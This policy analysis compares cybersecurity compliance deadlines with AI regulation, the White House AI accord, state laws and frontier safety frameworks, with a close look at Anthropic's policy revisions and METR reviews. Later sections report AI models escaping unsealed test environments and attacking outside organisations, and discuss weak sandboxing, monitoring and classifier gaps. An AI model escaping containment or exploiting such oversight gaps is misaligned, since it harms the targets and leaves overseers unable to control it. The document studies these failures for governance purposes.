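Goldstein and colleagues called the catalogue "a clear example of the security burden falling on the customer". They wanted software makers to remove flaws before selling their products, so that a new entry would be a surprise. That hadn't happened by 5 December 2026, when the catalogue had 1,814 entries, 75 of them with deadlines in the previous 60 days, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. This is about 37 deadlines a month, roughly twice the rate at which CISA was adding flaws in 2023.

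## AI obligations that arrive by date

Governments have also begun to give AI developers requirements with deadlines. The largest set is in the European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024 and phases in its duties over three years. In the United States, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump in September 2026 and agreed to their first deadlines in December. In both cases, officials set dates before the technical standards were ready. The EU responded by moving its date, while the American companies plan to hire auditors and have minimum standards in place a month later.

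### The EU's timetable

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them unfairly because of the score. It places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. It sets separate duties for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT.

| What takes effect | Original date | Current date |
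|---|---|---|
| The original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The European Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
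| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. For the most powerful models, the developer must also test for serious risks, reduce the ones it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

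The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission (the EU's executive) could fine anyone for ignoring them. Defence contractors were in a similar position after 2017, when they had to meet 110 requirements and hardly anyone checked. But everybody knew from the start when the EU's period without fines would end, so a developer that did nothing in the first year risked being fined after that date.

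### Why the high-risk duties moved

A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and cybersecurity. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, has to work out how many good candidates the software can wrongly reject, and whether it can make more mistakes with older applicants than with younger ones. Europe's standards bodies were supposed to answer such questions in technical standards, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply.

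In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties until standards or other support were ready. Duties for high-risk uses would begin six months after the Commission confirmed this, and duties for products would begin 12 months after. Even without that confirmation, they would begin no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

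The European Parliament and the member states kept the two backstop dates and dropped the condition. Their amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, became law in July 2026, just before the duties for hiring and credit scoring were due to start.

The EU considered applying the obligations only once the standards were ready, but chose fixed dates instead. The condition matched the problem better, since the missing standards were the reason for the delay. But it would have given companies as little as six months' notice of their deadline. It would also have given many of the experts who write the standards a reason to work slowly, because they work for companies that will have to follow them. Fixed dates avoid both problems, but if the standards are late again, the EU will face a deadline without them, as it did in 2026.

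The best argument for delay was that companies would otherwise have spent money guessing what the rules required. A small firm might have paid lawyers to interpret "appropriate", built its product around their answer, and then had to rebuild it when the standard came out. Many member states had also been late in naming the authorities that would enforce the duties.

Opponents replied that people turned down for a job or a loan by faulty software would have to wait another 16 months for protection. The Commission could also have written its own "common specifications", which the Act allows when the standards bodies don't deliver. These would probably have been rougher than the standards, but companies would have had something to follow.

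Less obviously, the delay could also leave more systems exempt from the Act's high-risk duties. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is mostly exempt until its maker changes the design significantly, with an exception for systems meant for public authorities. A hiring tool that went on sale in October 2027 could therefore escape duties that would apply to the same tool in January 2028. The delay gives companies 16 more months to bring out exempt products, and a reason to release them before the duties begin.

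The EU handled its postponement better than the Defense Department handled CMMC's, because it announced new dates at the same time and left the rest of the law largely in place. But it risks the same loss of credibility. Companies that prepared for August 2026 paid for work that their rivals could put off, so they may be slower to prepare for December 2027.

The EU could also have the same problem with self-assessment that arose with contractors' scores. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the company assesses its own system and signs a declaration that the system complies. National authorities can inspect it later, but unless they inspect fairly often, the declarations will be about as reliable as a contractor's self-reported score of 110.

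### What the Commission has enforced

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and order a developer to fix a model or take it off the market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their annual sales. This is government assessment, so the developer doesn't choose or pay the assessor.

These powers were soon tested for the first time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, partly to find out whether the breaches had affected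 anyone in the EU. In early December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened, because it exempts research and the models were in testing when they got out. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers disputed the Act's reach when the inquiry became public (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The exemption makes sense for a model that can't affect anyone outside the laboratory, but much less for one that has just hacked another company.

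A developer may be able to argue that a dangerous event happened in a phase the law doesn't cover, which is a scope problem like those in the cybersecurity programmes. But that argument will take place in public and a court can settle it, whereas a server missing from an agency's inventory can go unnoticed for years.

The Commission also has to be careful about how it treats companies that disclose their own failures. If it fines OpenAI and Anthropic heavily for incidents they made public, other developers may look less hard for their own. The duty to report serious incidents helps because hiding one is a further violation, but it helps only if someone discovers the hidden incident.

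The regulator does not appear to have fined any model developer or issued orders against one in the first four months, so there is no evidence yet on whether enforcement makes models safer. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, but developers can release new models in that time.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is two pages long. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The chief executives or other leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Later White House statements list SpaceX instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six.

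As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it calls for four layers of checking:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
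3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

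It had no deadlines either until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
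| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The last item is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as writing that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by that date.

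A company could meet all three December deadlines by naming a team, signing a contract and publishing a plan, without changing how it trains or tests its models. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company that signs a contract on 31 December for an audit ending in 2028 will still have met its commitment. Similarly, the Secret Service updated its zero-trust plan quickly but was very slow to move its servers to IPv6.

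These are sensible first steps, though, and the companies agreed to take them about three months after signing. CMMC's second version took almost four years to go from announcement to finished regulations. A voluntary agreement can move faster because nobody has to write rules that will stand up in court.

It isn't clear what would happen to a company that missed a date. On 15 October, the task force started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. That period would end on 12 February 2027, 12 days after the last of the accord's deadlines. The task force's leaders have warned companies that they won't tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility, and one leader is setting up a system for reporting incidents. But according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their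 first official meeting.

### Auditing before there are standards

An audit compares an organisation's practices with written criteria. For a defence contractor, the criteria are the 110 requirements and their 320 objectives. An auditor who starts work at an AI company on 31 December will have no minimum standards to use until the end of January, and those will be internal. The auditor can still do useful work, but mostly by checking whether the company keeps its own promises.

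Suppose a company's policy requires software to monitor every test in which a model could reach the internet, and an engineer to review each alert within an hour. The auditor can pick 200 recent tests and check whether the software was running. The auditor can also have a harmless program try to contact an outside address and time the engineer's response. Either check might have caught the sort of failure that let models out in the summer of 2026.

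The auditor can't easily judge whether responding within an hour is fast enough. If another company promises to respond within a day, both could pass, although the second company's limit gives an escaped model 24 times as long. FedRAMP's new indicators have the same weakness because each cloud provider chooses its own target.

Someone could also evaluate a model by trying to make it do something dangerous and judging the risk from the results, without relying on controls. This is closer to an outcome measure, but it requires rarer skills, and the methods are still changing. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. The accord allows either an "auditor" or an "evaluator", so one company could hire a firm to read its policies while another hires a team to attack its model.

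The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They know their own systems well, so they could write good ones. But they also have a reason to set a minimum that all six already meet.

### Who audits, what they see and who reads the report

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an audit, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could presumably then audit them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who can do the work, but she is right about the gap. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, adds that rules would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

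CMMC and FedRAMP also let companies choose and pay their assessors, but both programmes at least had an accreditation system, and FedRAMP could discipline Kratos. Under the accord, nobody is responsible for accrediting or disciplining assessors.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern and that have no other significant business with those companies. It says evaluators should keep control over what they write, and their pay shouldn't depend on what they find. It also recommends that each company have several evaluators, who should be free to disclose how much they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.

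Anthropic had gone further than the accord requires by October. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, the kind of access employees have, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

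Anthropic's independence rules include a ban on holding equity in the company. Accenture may well satisfy those rules, but its partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude would make it hard to meet the forum's condition about other business. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. One reason for doubt is that Anthropic still picks its evaluators and decides how long they stay. Even so, an outsider that can investigate and publish its findings is in a much better position than the firms that assessed GCC High.

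At the other signatories, an auditor's access will depend on the contract. Under the accord, the auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's board, and the company has no duty to show it to the government or the public. Directors can order changes that an outside reader can't, and an auditor may be franker in a private report. But a customer or regulator couldn't tell a thorough audit from a shallow one. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, which could ask for the reports if he gave it the authority.

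The accord probably won't repeat CMMC's queue for assessors, because it covers six companies rather than 80,000. But evaluators whom everyone trusts may be scarce. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some existing evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded a lot of AI safety research. If each political camp rejects the other's evaluators, a company can hire whichever one is convenient and dismiss complaints as partisan.

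### California and New York

Two states have turned some of the companies' promises into law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor. Both are aimed mainly at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

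| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
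| Outside audit | Not required | Not required |

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers and makes it illegal for a developer to make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. This gives California something like a False Claims Act for AI safety that applies even when the government isn't a customer. As the MORSECORP case suggests, protecting these employees may turn out to be one of the most useful parts of the law. The $1 million fine is tiny for these companies, since one with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than a day.

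Both laws rely on a framework that the developer writes for itself. Since California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise as little as possible, in language vague enough that nobody can prove a breach. Publication encourages companies to promise more and to be more specific, because customers and journalists can compare their promises.

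A bigger problem for California is how SB 53 defines the incidents that trigger a deadline. Under the law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that escapes from a test and hacks another company without hurting anyone might not qualify, unless it meets one of the law's other definitions, such as deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The breaches of summer 2026 were near misses that a regulator would want to know about. CISA avoided this weakness in its patching directive by deciding for itself when a flaw was serious enough to trigger a deadline.

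The dates and duties may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override those laws. But neither state needs a technical standard or an accredited assessor before its law can work, so the causes of the EU's delay and CMMC's suspension don't apply to them.

### Section 1513 and defence contracts

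The Defense Department will probably regulate AI security through its contracts. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law, tells the department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must address risks such as spies among a developer's staff, tampering with training data and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The requirements should be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering could do.

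Congress told the department to draw on existing standards such as NIST's and to write the framework into its purchasing rules. The framework can be an extension of CMMC. The department's progress report to Congress was due in mid-June 2026, and the department suspended CMMC's outside assessments about four weeks later. It does not seem to have issued a draft contract rule by early December.

Section 1513 sets no date by which contractors must comply. The danger is that its requirements will arrive very late. If they take as long as CMMC's second version did, a framework finished in early 2027 would reach contracts around the end of 2030. The models in those contracts would be several generations newer than the ones the drafters had in mind.

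The section also applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, and it covers data and source code as well as weights. A small subcontractor that hosts one modest model could end up with duties designed for a company like OpenAI, much as large contractors have demanded CMMC Level 2 from suppliers that never touch CUI. The instruction to match requirements to the harm should prevent this if contracting officers can judge the harm, but many of them have had trouble with the easier question of which contracts involve CUI.

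Once the requirements are in contracts, they will have more force than the accord, because a supplier that knowingly misstates its security can face a False Claims Act suit. But they will mainly protect models from theft and sabotage. A well-secured model could still act as an intruder from inside the laboratory, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did in the summer of 2026.

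## AI safeguards triggered by capability

California and New York require developers to publish frontier safety frameworks, which began as voluntary policies. The main duties in these frameworks depend on what a model can do rather than on the date. The developer names a capability that could cause great harm, sets a threshold at which the danger becomes serious, tests new models against that threshold, and adds safeguards when a model reaches it.

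The usual example of a capability that triggers safeguards is helping people make biological weapons. The threshold might be a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make one. Developers can't test that directly, so they use substitutes such as uplift trials, in which some volunteers plan part of the task with the model's help and others plan it without. If the volunteers who use the model do much better, the developer has to block dangerous answers and protect the model from theft.

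Like a maturity model, an AI safety framework has ordered levels, but a company moves up them because its product has become more dangerous, whether or not the company has got better at managing the danger. New duties therefore apply as the risk increases. However, the developer usually defines the threshold, runs the test and declares the result, whereas a defence contractor could give itself a false score but couldn't change the 110 requirements.

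### Three companies' ladders

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
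|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model itself, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Weapons, hacking, manipulating people, automated AI research, undermining human control |
| Thresholds | Two for weapons, one for each of the others | "High" and "Critical" | "Critical capability levels" |
| What follows | Planned safeguards and a published analysis of the risk | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | A plan to reduce the risk and a safety review before release |

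Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, although it puts safeguards against hacking on the models it releases. OpenAI no longer includes manipulation in its voluntary thresholds. It decided in 2025 to handle that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models, Fortune (2025) reported. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks named in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

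OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model rated above medium risk. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar, according to Fortune. Part of this change is relabelling, because the old rating took safeguards into account and the new one measures capability before safeguards, but the exception for matching a rival's release is a real loosening. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, found the new structure more sensible but objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, which left the framework "not much of a commitment" in practice.

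Google DeepMind's framework also allows adjustments if other developers don't adopt similar measures. So rivals' conduct is a second trigger for each company, and it can loosen the company's safeguards even if its own model is as dangerous as before.

### Anthropic's third safety level

Anthropic has the longest public record of using and revising staged safeguards. Early versions grouped them into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic first applied the third level, ASL-3, on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

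Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models crossed the weapons threshold. It could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having established that the model crossed it. Since October 2024, its policy had required it to show that a model was far enough below a threshold to go without the safeguards. A patching deadline that starts only when somebody scans for flaws can be avoided by not scanning. Under a rule like Anthropic's, a developer gains nothing by skipping the test, because it must still show that the model is safe enough without safeguards.

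The timing also shows the advantage of tying safeguards to a model's capability rather than to a fixed date. If a law had required these safeguards from January 2026, Opus 4 could have been on sale for seven months without them. If it had required them from January 2025, Anthropic would have been paying to protect models it judged too weak to need protection.

The main deployment safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with weapons. Anthropic also uses outside testers, rewards people who find ways around the classifiers, and exempts vetted users. The security plans on its policy page included requiring a second person's approval before anyone could access the model's weights, and planting fake weights as bait for thieves (Anthropic, 2026).

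On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to stop. The change excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model.

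That argument is reasonable for amateurs, the people this threshold concerns, but less reassuring for a foreign intelligence service, which needs help from only one employee. Anthropic's 2026 industry-wide recommendations call for protection against malicious insiders at the highest threshold, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet them on its own.

The safeguards also needed checking after they were activated. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its past risk rating for this kind of weapon as a result. The gap lasted for most of the time between activation and disclosure. The trigger had activated the safeguards as intended, but monthly test attacks would have been a better guide to whether they still worked.

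### Corrections and lowered bars

Anthropic publishes each revision with its reasons, so outsiders can compare the changes with what was about to happen:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | What was near |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Up to six months between full tests, instead of three | The short interval led to rushed tests | It had just finished a round three days late |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Thresholds don't come in neat levels | First use of ASL-3, two months away |
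| May 2025 | More insiders left out of ASL-3 | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk | First use of ASL-3, eight days away |
| February 2026 | No more promise to pause regardless of rivals | Pausing alone could let careless rivals set the pace | A research threshold that was becoming hard to rule out |
| July 2026 | Research threshold not met if overall progress is steady | Steady progress doesn't point to a runaway | The same kind of threshold, at a higher level |

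The October 2024 change looks like a correction. Anthropic reviewed its first year and voluntarily disclosed four lapses, including a late round of tests and some tests that left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The three-day delay hardly matters, and a more thorough test every six months may well find more than a hurried one every three months. The March 2025 change is mixed. Anthropic withdrew a promise shortly before it would have taken effect, but the same revision added a further weapons threshold above the one that triggered ASL-3.

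The clearest case of a lowered standard is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The policy had been a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that from the start this meant pausing if the safeguards weren't ready. The rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said Anthropic could not commit to following the recommendations on its own.

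Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate the work of entry-level AI researchers. But it wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. The rewrite removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one.

The change removed the promise to stop but kept the analysis attached to the old threshold. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had already published a report of that kind for Opus 4.6, and the new policy requires a Risk Report on all its main models every three to six months.

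Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. The argument about rivals is serious. If a careful developer stops for a year and three careless ones don't, the world may be no safer, and the careful developer loses its influence. But Anthropic wrote in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice, so nobody learned whether a pause would have led rivals to pause too.

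Anthropic has kept a narrower version of its commitment to pause. If it has a very capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level has a strong safety case, it will delay until it matches them. In many other situations, such as a close race with one careless rival, Anthropic decides whether to pause.

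Some revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. The trust had not used that power for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Measuring an acceleration

The threshold that remained after February concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic now considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to increase further.

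If computing power grows as usual, doubling the overall pace of progress requires AI to more than double the pace of work on algorithms. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the pace means reaching 81 in one year. With computing power still improving threefold, algorithms have to improve by a factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27, or 3 × 3 × 3, which is three normal years of progress in one. If AI only doubled the pace of work on algorithms, the overall factor would be 3 × 9 = 27 instead of 81.

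The February text could be read to mean that doubling researchers' productivity was enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic ruled out that reading in April. In July it added that the threshold is not met when AI merely offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI, and AI restores it to normal. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, but the threshold is not met.

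Anthropic says it made the July change because such a trend might simply continue, while the threshold is meant to mark the start of a runaway. The change fits that purpose. But a company seeing such a trend would already depend on AI for much of its research, which is dangerous in itself if the AI is untrustworthy. Both clarifications also made the threshold harder to reach.

Anthropic's evidence about its own pace has been thin. Its February 2026 report concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and noted that the judgement about the threshold rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Staff see the work up close, but 16 people's guesses about how much AI speeds them up are a weak basis for such an important decision.

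METR returned to the subject in November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the July revision took effect, was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it warned investors on 2 November that it might imminently reach the threshold. It also admitted that it had once failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards, according to a news briefing, Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026). On 9 November it said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall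 progress, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic would keep moving the threshold indefinitely. It could have waited for more evidence, though its policy also allowed it to act on an expectation. However, a company must disclose risks in a share prospectus and also wants to impress buyers, so a declaration there is hard to read as a simple admission against interest.

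It is also unclear how much the declaration changes. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, run ambitious security research and publish its findings, but it doesn't have to stop development. An outside review is required when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. In November the company had crossed the threshold based on future models, but its newest released model had not, so perhaps no existing model triggers the review.

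Anthropic accepts that this arrangement is second best. Its policy says third parties should probably decide which developers must argue for their systems' safety and whether the arguments are good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside companies, and would set speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic plans to produce a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

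### METR's October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that risk from its models was low. For misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, it gives three main reasons: the models probably can't do much serious harm in secret, they probably don't have severe hidden flaws in their goals, and Anthropic's monitoring and restrictions would probably stop many of the remaining harms.

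METR reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not its facts.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. Their agreement is therefore much less durable than it looks, because each new model is likely to be more capable, so their main reason for agreeing will weaken first.

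They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. These views are compatible, just as a doctor can think a patient is probably healthy and still say that the scan was too crude to find a small tumour.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who read all 186 pages carefully could still have overestimated the monitoring.

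Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions after receiving Anthropic's comments, so readers got the kind of critical judgement that GCC High's assessors had reportedly given only in private. But the power to veto could still make the next reviewer cautious, even though Anthropic didn't use it this time.

METR later got much more access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions also mean that outsiders have to trust METR on the points that matter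 most.

Anthropic commissions a separate outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own policy. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass it with safeguards that don't work. The Federal Housing Finance Agency similarly complied with the law while its security programme was not effective.

### A test environment with a way out

The Risk Report lists sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment) among the measures that block harmful actions during training and tests. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its test environments had not been sealed.

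Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models reached real outside systems during hacking tests. One evaluation partner had built all the tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests, so isolation was the most important protection left. A quick attempt to reach an outside website before each run would have shown that the models were not isolated.

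Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) called the incidents partly "a failure of operational security". The search for them had a similar problem. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, using an AI agent to find the relevant ones. It found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. But the agent had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an outside review, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

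Anthropic then searched again without relying on its beliefs about which tests were connected to the internet. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew what they looked like, and it used its own model to judge its own models' behaviour.

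In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Checking the connection would therefore not have prevented the incident. Giving models internet access was the institute's standard practice for hacking tests at the time, but the institute has since changed that practice.

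## Designing staged AI requirements that avoid these failures

CMMC, FedRAMP and the White House accord all let a company choose and pay the people who check it. Lawmakers could change this for AI, and a large experiment with polluting factories suggests the change would help.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, many of the more polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the regulator an annual environmental audit by an auditor they hire. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors can't have been taking all the readings. This happened even though the regulator certified the auditors, could strike off any who filed false reports, and barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row.

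Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of the factories for new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
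3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The researchers also re-measured pollution at some of the factories that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of these auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from picking better auditors.

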